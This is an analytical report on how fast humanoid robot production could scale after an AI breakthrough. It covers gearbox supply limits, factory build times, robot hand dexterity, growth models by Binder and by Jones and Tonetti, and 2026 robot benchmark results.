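### How fast output grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate what a sudden rise in demand would do. One looks at how fast production of other goods grew after wars created a similar shock. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year:

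| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |

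They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude drones and rubber. Even with government money, the United States needed four years to build a rubber industry from almost nothing.

Epoch AI assumes the doubling time for humanoid output will have lengthened to nine months by the end of 2027, so output will be growing 2.5-fold a year. A shock would raise growth to 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, three years of such growth gives 9 to 34 million a year, which Epoch rounds to 10 to 30 million. With the smaller speed-up for drones, the figure would be only about 5 million.

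Denain and Rivière are unsure whether wars make a good comparison. Governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make, but a robot that could replace a large share of manual workers might attract far more money than any product in the table.

### Factories and workers

The other method counts what manufacturers would need. Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it can actually make 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for car factories. Making 10 million a year would then take 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

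RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so these estimates depend on its output rising 12- to 40-fold. The company plans to employ 500 people there. At that ratio, making 10 million robots would take nearly 800,000 workers. That is a small fraction of the US manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to be the main limit.

The time it takes to build factories matters more. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced trial cars eight months after work began, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months, and Western ones take two years or more. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow little faster than it already was until new factories open.

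A simple calculation shows how much the wait matters. Suppose humanoid output keeps doubling every nine months until the new factories open. With a one-year wait, it reaches about 500,000 a year at the end of 2028. To get from there to 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030, it has to grow between 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold a year, and the upper figure is about as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War. Keeping those growth rates and changing only the wait gives:

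| Wait for new factories | Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 6 months (fastest in China) | 5.6–13 million |
| 12 months (typical in China) | 5–10 million |
| 24 months (new factory in the West) | 4–5.7 million |

The longer wait would reduce output much more if existing manufacturers could not keep expanding in the meantime. If output stayed at 200,000 a year for the two years, it would reach only 0.6 to 0.9 million by the end of 2030.

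China made about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Western building times would therefore affect world output mainly if Western countries kept Chinese robots out. Those countries could then save time by converting car factories, which Denain and Rivière think takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Tesla is trying this in California. In July 2026 it was still installing its first Optimus production lines in a building where it used to make cars, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk called the robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

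### Why gearboxes limit output

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A robot's knee needs to turn slowly and with enough torque to lift the body. A gearbox, or reducer, reduces the motor's speed and increases its torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for example, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly 100 times the torque. The gears must fit together precisely, because a little looseness at the shoulder becomes a large error at the hand.

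A humanoid needs a gearbox at each major joint, typically 20 to 40 in all. Denain and Rivière distinguish three types. Planetary gearboxes suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and cycloidal ones are common in elbows. Strain wave gears fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers because they use a thin gear that bends as it turns.

| Gearbox | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply |
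|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Each humanoid in this calculation needs all three types, so manufacturers could make at most 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Todd's billion robots would need 22 billion gearboxes, about 1,300 times current output.

The limit of 500,000 assumes that humanoid makers get every gearbox in the world, although other industries need them too. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says estimating demand for robot parts is "nearly impossible", partly because robots have no standard list of components.

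Gearbox makers had spare capacity in 2025. Leaderdrive, China's largest supplier of strain wave gears for robots, sold 425,000 that year and used only 68% of its capacity, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). A lack of orders seems to have limited its output more than a lack of machines did.

If gearbox makers expanded enough, other parts would run short next. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million, and servo motors for 4.5 million. To make 5 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need ten times as many planetary and cycloidal gearboxes, four times as many sensors and encoders, and three times as many roller screws. Denain and Rivière think the real supply of the parts other than gearboxes is probably larger than their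 data show.

Epoch AI expects gearbox output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. It thinks output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. Gearbox factories don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily.

A 10-fold rise in three years requires 2.2-fold growth each year, and a 30-fold rise requires 3.1-fold. Leaderdrive's sales grew 1.7-fold in 2025. Some suppliers of complete joints expect to grow much faster. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026. At 22 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 45,000 humanoids. But this is one company's forecast,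 and it may be easier to assemble more joints than to cut more of the gears inside them.

### How dexterous hands could delay large-scale production

The robot in these calculations is fairly basic, without very dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors that move a joint) in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière. They estimate that the number of gearboxes per robot could triple or more if much of the industry copied this design.

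The number of gearboxes could more than triple. If each hand had 50 finger actuators and every one needed its own precision gearbox, the total would rise from 22 to 122, about 5.5 times as many. It would roughly triple if the two hands had 50 between them.

As long as gearboxes are what limits production, the number of robots falls in proportion to the number of gearboxes in each. The next table applies this to Denain and Rivière's ranges for the end of 2030, assuming that robots need more of all three types:

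| Gearboxes per humanoid | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| 44 | 0.75–1.5 million | 2.5–5 million | above 7.5 million |
| 66 | 0.5–1 million | 1.7–3.3 million | above 5 million |

More dexterous hardware therefore delays large-scale production. If gearbox output grew 10- to 30-fold in three years, it would double every 7 to 11 months, and tripling the gearboxes in each robot would delay any given level of robot output by 12 to 17 months. Under current expansion plans, gearbox output would double about every two years, and the delay would be just over three years.

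Simpler hands might cause no delay. Fingers use strain wave gears, and the world makes enough of these to build 500,000 humanoids a year with 12 left over for each robot, or six per hand. If each hand needed 25, the limit would fall from 500,000 to about 190,000 humanoids a year.

But that surplus may not exist. CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) gives the capacity and expansion plans of three large makers, including Harmonic Drive of Japan. Their current and planned capacity, plus that of Leaderdrive's existing factories, comes to about 5.9 million gears a year, roughly half of Denain and Rivière's 12 million. Smaller makers would add to this, but if the true total is close to 6 million, 500,000 humanoids would use all of these gears even without better hands. Finger gears are also much smaller than other strain wave gears, and existing suppliers may not be equipped to make enough of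 them.

Denain and Rivière are not sure that hands will be a serious obstacle. They expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where robots don't need fully dexterous hands. They also note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has used better software to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A forecaster who expects software to make up for simple hands can therefore assume millions more robots by 2030 than one who expects every robot to have hands like Optimus's.

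### If the breakthrough comes later

Denain and Rivière chose the end of 2027 to make their estimates concrete, not because they predict a breakthrough then. Without assuming a breakthrough, IDC (2026) expects annual sales of about 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Assuming one at the end of 2027 raises 2030 output to roughly 4 to 20 times these forecasts. Bank of America's forecast already looks high, since it included 90,000 humanoids in 2026, but Counterpoint had counted about 38,000 by the end of September.

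Epoch AI also released a set of forecasting questions on the website Metaculus. Forecasters there give an 80% chance that some organisation or country will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. They expect Chinese companies to make about two-thirds of the world's high-precision gearboxes by the end of 2030. Only 31 people answered the first question and 11 the second.

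Metaculus estimates of what robots will be able to do suggest that the end of 2027 is early. The estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030, and the estimate for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own is August 2032. Most manual jobs are easier than building a house, but it would be surprising if robots could do most of those jobs years before they could assemble a computer.

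A delay in the breakthrough could cause a shorter delay in mass production. If the breakthrough came at the end of 2029 instead of 2027, and humanoid output kept doubling every nine months until then, manufacturers would already be making about 1.3 million a year when demand took off. With the same one-year wait for new factories and the same growth afterwards, they would reach 5 to 10 million a year only five to nine months later than in the original scenario.

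But this requires someone to buy more than a million humanoids a year before robots can do most manual work. If demand from shows and laboratories disappeared and output stayed at 200,000 a year, the delay would be the full two years. How much the date of the breakthrough matters therefore depends on how output grows beforehand, which is the trend that Denain and Rivière trust least.

### Comparison with Binder's robot numbers

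Binder's simulated economy has 20 million robots in total about four years after full automation if factories run round the clock. Denain and Rivière instead estimate yearly production. If production grows along the path used above for factory building times, their plausible range adds up to between 4 and 7 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If yearly output doubled again in 2031, the total four years after the breakthrough would be 11 to 21 million.

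The top of that range matches Binder's figure of 20 million robots, but Binder counts only robots in the United States, while Denain and Rivière count robots worldwide. If each robot needed three times as many gearboxes, Denain and Rivière's total would fall to between 4 and 7 million, even after four years.

Binder's planner can also add robots faster because the model groups gearboxes with all other machinery and doesn't limit them separately. Robots and AI do all the work in his factories, whereas Denain and Rivière assume human workers and managers, and no superintelligent AI to run the expansion. They expect robots to speed up production only after manufacturers have made the first few waves of them.

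Using robots to staff the assembly plants would not help much by itself, since the plants need relatively few workers. Robots that could build factories faster would help somewhat more. In the calculation above, cutting the wait for a new factory from a year to six months raises output at the end of 2030 by 12% to 33%. Doubling the supply of gearboxes could double output, if manufacturers could also get enough of the other parts. Early robots would therefore speed up growth most by making gearboxes, but they may not be able to do such precise work.

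## How much dexterity industrial production needs

Complicated robot hands would use scarce gearboxes and slow robot production, so it matters how many jobs need them. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in July 2026, Binder estimates that a third of the tasks in a self-reproducing economy involve movement and handling. He thinks fairly crude arms and grippers could do most of that work if an AGI controlled them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

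### Which tasks need hands

Binder uses his input-output tables to imagine an economy whose only purpose is to build more of itself, with robots and computers in place of workers. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, leaving mainly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. The growth rate of such an economy therefore doesn't depend on whether robots could replace waiters, doctors or babysitters.

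For each remaining occupation, Binder takes the list of work activities in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. He then judges what a machine would need to take it over:

| What the task needs | Share of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the task disappears) or a remote worker | over half | paperwork, data collection, coordination |
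| Control of a machine | 6% | driving a truck, running a crane |
| Looking or measuring | 8% | reading an instrument, checking a part |
| Movement and hands | 33% | fitting parts, bolting steel, repairing equipment |

By definition, an AGI could do the remote work without a body. Engineers would replace a driver or crane operator by adding sensors to the machine and connecting them to the AI. Mines already use driverless trucks. Fixed instruments could do most of the looking and measuring, and drones or robot dogs could take readings in hard-to-reach places.

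Factory jobs account for half of the manual work (about 16.5% of all tasks), outdoor jobs such as construction for 32% (about 10.5% of all tasks), and maintenance and repair for 18% (about 6% of all tasks).

The 33% could understate how much labour is manual, because Binder counts activities rather than hours. If O*NET lists ten activities for a welder and four are manual, the welder counts as 40% manual, even if welding fills most of the day.

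### Why crude hands might be enough

Factories already have robot arms that are stronger and more precise than any person's, and some can lift 2,300 kilograms. Companies use them mainly for repetitive work because someone has to plan every movement in advance, and setting up an arm costs several times as much as buying it. Binder expects an AGI to remove most of the setup cost. The AGI could also handle exceptions, so a process that fails once in a thousand attempts would no longer need a person standing by.

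People still do the factory work that varies too much to program, such as picking parts out of a bin, packing goods of different shapes and handling floppy materials. To judge whether robot bodies could do this work, Binder looks at teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. He notes in his August article that operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures. More recently, researchers have recorded people using simple grippers for a wide range of household and tabletop tasks, though few of the recordings involve tools or much force. Binder isn't sure whether the grippers are the reason, but he points out that a factory could mount the tool directly on a robot arm.

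Some people also do manual tasks without full use of their hands. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People whose fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic become clumsy but can still pick up a glass filled to the brim.

These examples show that people can do a lot without touch in their fingertips, but they don't show that people could do it without feeling any force. Someone who wears a body-powered hook still has their arm and shoulder muscles, which sense how hard they are pulling. A robot would need force sensors to match this. Such sensors exist, and Denain and Rivière count torque sensors among the ordinary parts of a humanoid. The examples also provide little evidence about speed.

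Companies could also redesign the work. They could run cables where a machine can reach them, use pins that guide parts into place and fit connectors that a robot can plug together, as underwater builders already do. A robot could replace a broken unit with a spare and leave the repair for a workbench, where it is easier. Brooks, who is sceptical of humanoid hands, notes that online retailers' soft packaging and the suction cups that grab it have already evolved together. *Toward deep automation* observes that human-like robots may seem the way of the future to someone who thinks of automation as replacing humans.

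Redesign would help little in existing plants, but they would soon be a minority. Once the economy's capital has doubled, at least half of it is new, and after three doublings at least seven-eighths of it is new.

Binder's case is less well supported for construction, where he admits he has not gone through the tasks one by one. He considers the remaining manual work coarse and heavy, and imagines machines such as a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket. Many of these machines don't exist yet, he thinks because no controller was capable of running them.

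Two kinds of work look hard to automate even to Binder. One is routing floppy cables, as in car wiring harnesses. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a complete harness. The other is work done by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a flange or a fastener inside a cabinet. Pushing hard in an awkward position is also difficult without something firm to brace against, which lets a person push about three times as hard as when standing free. Binder thinks a robot could brace itself by clamping onto something heavy. He guesses that if everything had to be automated today, a few percent of tasks would prove impossible.

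### Brooks on touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, notes that researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years. Factory robots still mostly grip with suction cups or two parallel fingers. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

Humanoid companies hope to give robots dexterity by training neural networks on videos of people using their hands. The same approach worked for speech, images and language, but Brooks argues that this was because engineers already knew how to capture the right data. Speech recognition uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what listeners need to hear. Image recognition uses networks modelled on the visual systems of animals. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to store and transmit language. Nobody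 has an equivalent technology for recording and replaying touch.

Recording what a hand feels would mean capturing many signals. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, while others respond to pressure or stretching skin. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

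She did still light the match, so the experiment also supports Binder. If lack of touch made every robot four times slower, so that a $30,000 robot replaced one worker instead of four, growth in the straight-line approximation to Binder's model would fall only from 0.79 to 0.71 per year. This assumes the robots eventually succeed, but a robot without touch might never finish a job that workers do by feel, such as one inside a cabinet where they can't see.

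Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most systems learn which movement to make for each sensor reading, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Capable AI could plausibly help with the planning. Some robots already combine a slower model that reasons about the task with a faster one that controls the movements. An AGI would presumably plan much better than today's models, but it would still lack any sensory data that the robot's hand doesn't provide.

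Brooks cites Holson's test tasks, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, as examples of what humanoids cannot do. Within months, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. This suggests that touch matters less for those tasks than Brooks thought, though Holson has since set harder ones.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Brooks disputes the idea that humanoids will be able to do every human job without changes to the workplace. Binder's argument requires only machines for heavy industry, and they can have any shape. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like people or today's models.

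### Whether AI could speed up hardware research

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robots would be unable to do many tasks even with perfect software. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can carry 4. The article cites one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Electric motors are part of the problem because they produce little torque for their weight, react slowly and work badly at small sizes.

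ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, is funding possible solutions, including skins that sense pressure through changes in voltage or magnetic fields, and artificial muscles made of fibres, fluids or stretchy materials. Other teams are trying to replace gears with magnets, or to use clutches to share one gearbox among several joints. If the magnet and clutch projects succeed, they could ease the gearbox shortage as well as improve robot hands.

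AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts, but Inference Magazine expects testing to remain slow. Finding out whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use requires making it and testing it for a month, unless a simulation can predict the result. How much AI speeds up hardware development therefore depends largely on how much physical testing simulations can replace.

A reader replied that after an intelligence explosion, AI could pilot the robots. People learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, and an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well. The reader remembered a video, probably at least ten years old, of a teleoperated robot tidying a messy house, and suspected that the hardware was better and cheaper than most people assume.

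This argument answers the problem of control well. A robot can do at least what human operators can make it do, and an AI could be faster and more patient than they are. But better control can't make a hand built to lift 4 kilograms lift 20. Human operators are also clumsy partly because they get so little touch and force information from the robot, and an AI would have the same trouble until the sensors improved.

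Inference Magazine accepts that better control of existing hardware would make robots economical for some tasks, but says it would fall short of "100% of human tasks". Heavy industry may not need 100%, so the important question is how much growth would be possible if robots still couldn't do some tasks.

### How far output can grow with tasks left over

Suppose an industry needs N workers to produce today's output, and machines take over all their work except a share u. Today's output then needs only uN workers. If the others all move into the remaining tasks, the N workers can produce up to 1/u times today's output.

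The next table applies this to Binder's shares. The last column estimates when output would reach the limit, using the growth path from his transition model with central robot costs and today's factory hours. This estimate assumes people fill the gaps without slowing growth.

| What robots still cannot do | Share left to people | Maximum increase in output | Doublings | Years to reach the limit |
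|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any manual work | 33% | 3 times | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Field and repair work | 16.5% | 6 times | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Repair work | 6% | 17 times | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| One task in twenty | 5% | 20 times | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Wiring and blind work, at a guess | 3% | 33 times | 5.1 | 10.4 |

Halving the share of work not yet automated allows the machine economy only one more doubling, because growth is exponential. It also gives engineers another one to two years to automate the remaining tasks. Binder expects they would probably finish by the time that economy was twenty times larger.

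The limit is higher if workers come from other industries, as in Forethought's scenario of AI-directed labour. Doubling the workforce doubles the limit, so output could grow sixfold even with no manual robots.

Some industries would run short of people much earlier than the average industry. Binder's fastest-growing economy needs machinery to make up 17% of output. If machinery reached that share by the time total output had doubled, machinery production would have grown about 31-fold. Machinery makers would then need one and a half times their present workforce if people still did 5% of the tasks, and ten times if people still did a third.

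How the leftover tasks are spread out also matters. A factory that needs a person for three minutes every hour still needs someone nearby. If that person can't serve other factories in between, a 5% share of the work could require far more than 5% of the original workers.

### What economists' weak-link models add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach much slower growth from a similar idea. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest ones, or "weak links", hold back everything else. In simplified form, output is

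Y = (∑ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 production follows a fixed recipe, so extra bolts are useless without extra nuts. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value extra bolts help a little, but infinitely many would still give only finite output.

Suppose people initially do every task, all tasks are equally important, and machines then take over all but a share u of them, producing unlimited output on the tasks they take over. If workers stay in their old jobs, total output grows by a factor of (1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)). If the freed workers spread across the remaining tasks, the factor is (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0, the second factor is 1/u, the same limit as before.

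| Share left to people | Workers stay put, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6 times | 3 times | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times |

The weak-link model therefore allows more growth than Binder's calculation does if workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they can't, even automating 95% of tasks raises output less than fourfold. The growth estimate thus depends heavily on how easily, for example, an office worker can become an electrician.

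The size of these limits doesn't explain why Jones and Tonetti forecast slow growth. In one set of simulations, machines improve as they have across US private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Output follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

Growth is slow mainly because machines take over tasks gradually. The two economists estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. At those rates, machines would need 176 and 71 years, respectively, to take over 95% of the tasks humans do today. The pace speeds up in the simulations, but they include no sudden jump like an AGI making half the tasks automatable at once. Investment in the model is also only 20% of output, whereas Binder's planner eventually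 invests nearly all of it.

If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, modeled output becomes infinite before 2060. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* projects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it takes from Jones. The paper is labeled preliminary, and its numbers differ between versions.

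The historical estimates are shaky too, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Under their central figures, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once. Companies would instead aim their research at whichever tasks were holding up production. The effect could be large for wiring harnesses, which people still assemble partly because their labour is cheap. If a shortage of harness workers became the main obstacle to building more factories, their wages and the reward for automating their work would rise sharply. But strong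 incentives don't guarantee quick success, as the long history of robot hands shows.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. They would remove the limits on office work, but without bodies they could not do the manual third of the work.

Many tasks that could hold back GDP wouldn't hold back heavy industry. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles the manual work in Binder's economy, and a new factory could avoid much of it by design. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) may therefore be right that GDP growth cannot accelerate until machines do the vast majority of tasks, even if steel and machinery output grows much sooner.

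### The wait between AGI and the start date

If AGI arrived but robots stayed useless, the immediate gain would be small. Jones and Tonetti calculate that doing all of today's cognitive work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 18%, if nothing else changed. Larger gains would have to come from office workers moving into manual jobs, or from better robot bodies.

Binder expects designing those robot bodies to add little delay, partly because the AGI operating the first robots could report exactly what went wrong. If AGI arrived in 2030, production could start growing almost at once, and energy output would double around 2034. If it arrived in 2036, Binder thinks millions of robots could already be at work.

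If Inference Magazine is right, the delay depends on how many prototypes engineers have to test. Suppose developing a good hand takes eight rounds, each with three months of design, two months of manufacturing and one month of testing under hard use, for a total of four years. If AI made design instant, the total would fall to two years, and if better simulations also halved the number of rounds, it would fall to one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how building and testing prototypes could still cause a delay of a year or more after AGI.

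Brooks predicted in 2025 that profitable humanoid robots with minimal dexterity would arrive after 2035. That would be more than five years after AGI if AGI arrives in 2030, but perhaps almost no time after it if AGI arrives in 2036. He did not consider how much AGI might speed up the research, so his date is probably too late if AGI arrives by 2030.

Even without dexterous robots, growth could begin soon after AGI if people did the manual work. If AGI arrived in 2030, today's industrial workforce could support a threefold rise in output by about 2035. If robots with good enough hands didn't arrive until 2038, growth would then stall for about three years, unless workers moved in from other industries.

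## What robots could do in 2026: speed, reliability and new surroundings

Crude arms and grippers could run a self-reproducing economy only if they were fast and reliable enough. In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that robots typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people, and that few could cope with unfamiliar objects or places. Robots improved quickly over the rest of the year. But at a quarter of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day replaces only about one worker, whereas Binder assumes it replaces four. If it also fails one time in twenty, people may have to do half as much work as it saves.

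### Epoch AI's five readiness levels

Rivière and Denain considered only autonomous robots, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow a fixed script or a remote operator. For each task they took the best robot of any shape and looked at how often it succeeded, how fast it worked, what it cost and whether it could adapt to new settings. They then placed the task on one of five levels:

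- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under narrow conditions.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and it pays.

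The five industrial tasks range from the lowest level to the highest:

| Task | Level | Best evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors, at 27 seconds each |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Three to five times slower than a person, often with low or unknown reliability |
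| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% success over an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Pick varied goods in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% success, close to human speed |

The perfect score for cables came on a fairly easy task, with rigid connectors and ports that were easy to reach. No robot had tried to wire a whole PC, which would mean working in a cramped case where the sockets are hard to see. The Chinese battery maker CATL reports a stronger result, saying that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But plugging in one end of a cable is much easier than laying out a whole wiring harness.

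The furniture robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

Warehouse robots do much better because their task is simple and companies can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks everything from books to bags of sweets, and alerts a person in the rare cases when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload boxes from containers faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%.

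### Why new surroundings matter most

Rivière and Denain use "transfer" to mean a robot's ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. They think robots remain in laboratories mainly because of poor transfer, and less because of slow speed.

Most demonstrations involve a robot that has practised one task in one setting. Holson told Scientific American that someone first guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times. Physical Intelligence gathered under nine hours of data for most of Holson's test tasks. When the company's robot unlocked a door in demonstrations, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock.

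Nine hours is a short time to train a robot for a job it will repeat all year, but companies can often automate such a job better with a conventional machine. The ability to transfer skills to new situations matters far more for a repair robot, because it may encounter a different fault on every call.

Transfer to new surroundings would matter even more during an industrial explosion, because so many factories would be new. Companies could build many copies of the same factory, so that robots trained in one could work in the next. This would help less on building sites, which differ from one another and change from day to day. If people still had to do all the outdoor work and repairs, that would be enough to halt growth after a sixfold rise in output.

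In February, Physical Intelligence's robots did two household tasks in places they had never seen, though they often failed at the first attempt. They folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and tidied bedrooms after training on data from about 104 other homes.

### Progress in late 2026

By November, general-purpose language models could learn some robot tasks from a few attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

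The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart from a conveyor in all ten scenes. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Heavy industry has more use for fitting rigid parts than for loading laundry, so these results are more favourable to Binder's argument than the overall score alone. However, the tests were run in simulation, and Rivière and Denain note that simulations predict real navigation better than real handling of objects.

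Tests on physical robots show similar progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a benchmark by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 attempts.

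Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most of the recent jump came from language models, while models built for robots stayed on the slower trend. The gains are larger than better coding alone would predict, so Playground thinks AI companies have begun training their language models for robot control.

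Language models are still a slow and expensive way to control a robot. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best model succeeds one time in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If those figures include the failed attempts, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50. Playground calculates that if progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the model would succeed nine times in ten, at about three minutes and $12 per success. At the slower two-year pace, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

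Even a model that never failed would cost about $230 per hour of robot work, unless computing got cheaper or the model needed less of it. Todd budgeted $10 an hour. If the cost fell by two-thirds a year, as he expects, it would take about two years to drop below $30. Companies might save money sooner by having a language model work out a task once and then reusing the code it wrote. *Robot-Use Agents* also mentions long delays between commands, because the model has to work out each one and send it over the internet, but expects engineers to overcome this.

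Specialised robot models are closer to factory use. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. In Google's tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, and speed rose by 20% to 30%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox rose from zero to 93%, and at taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, but success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52%.

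Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line.

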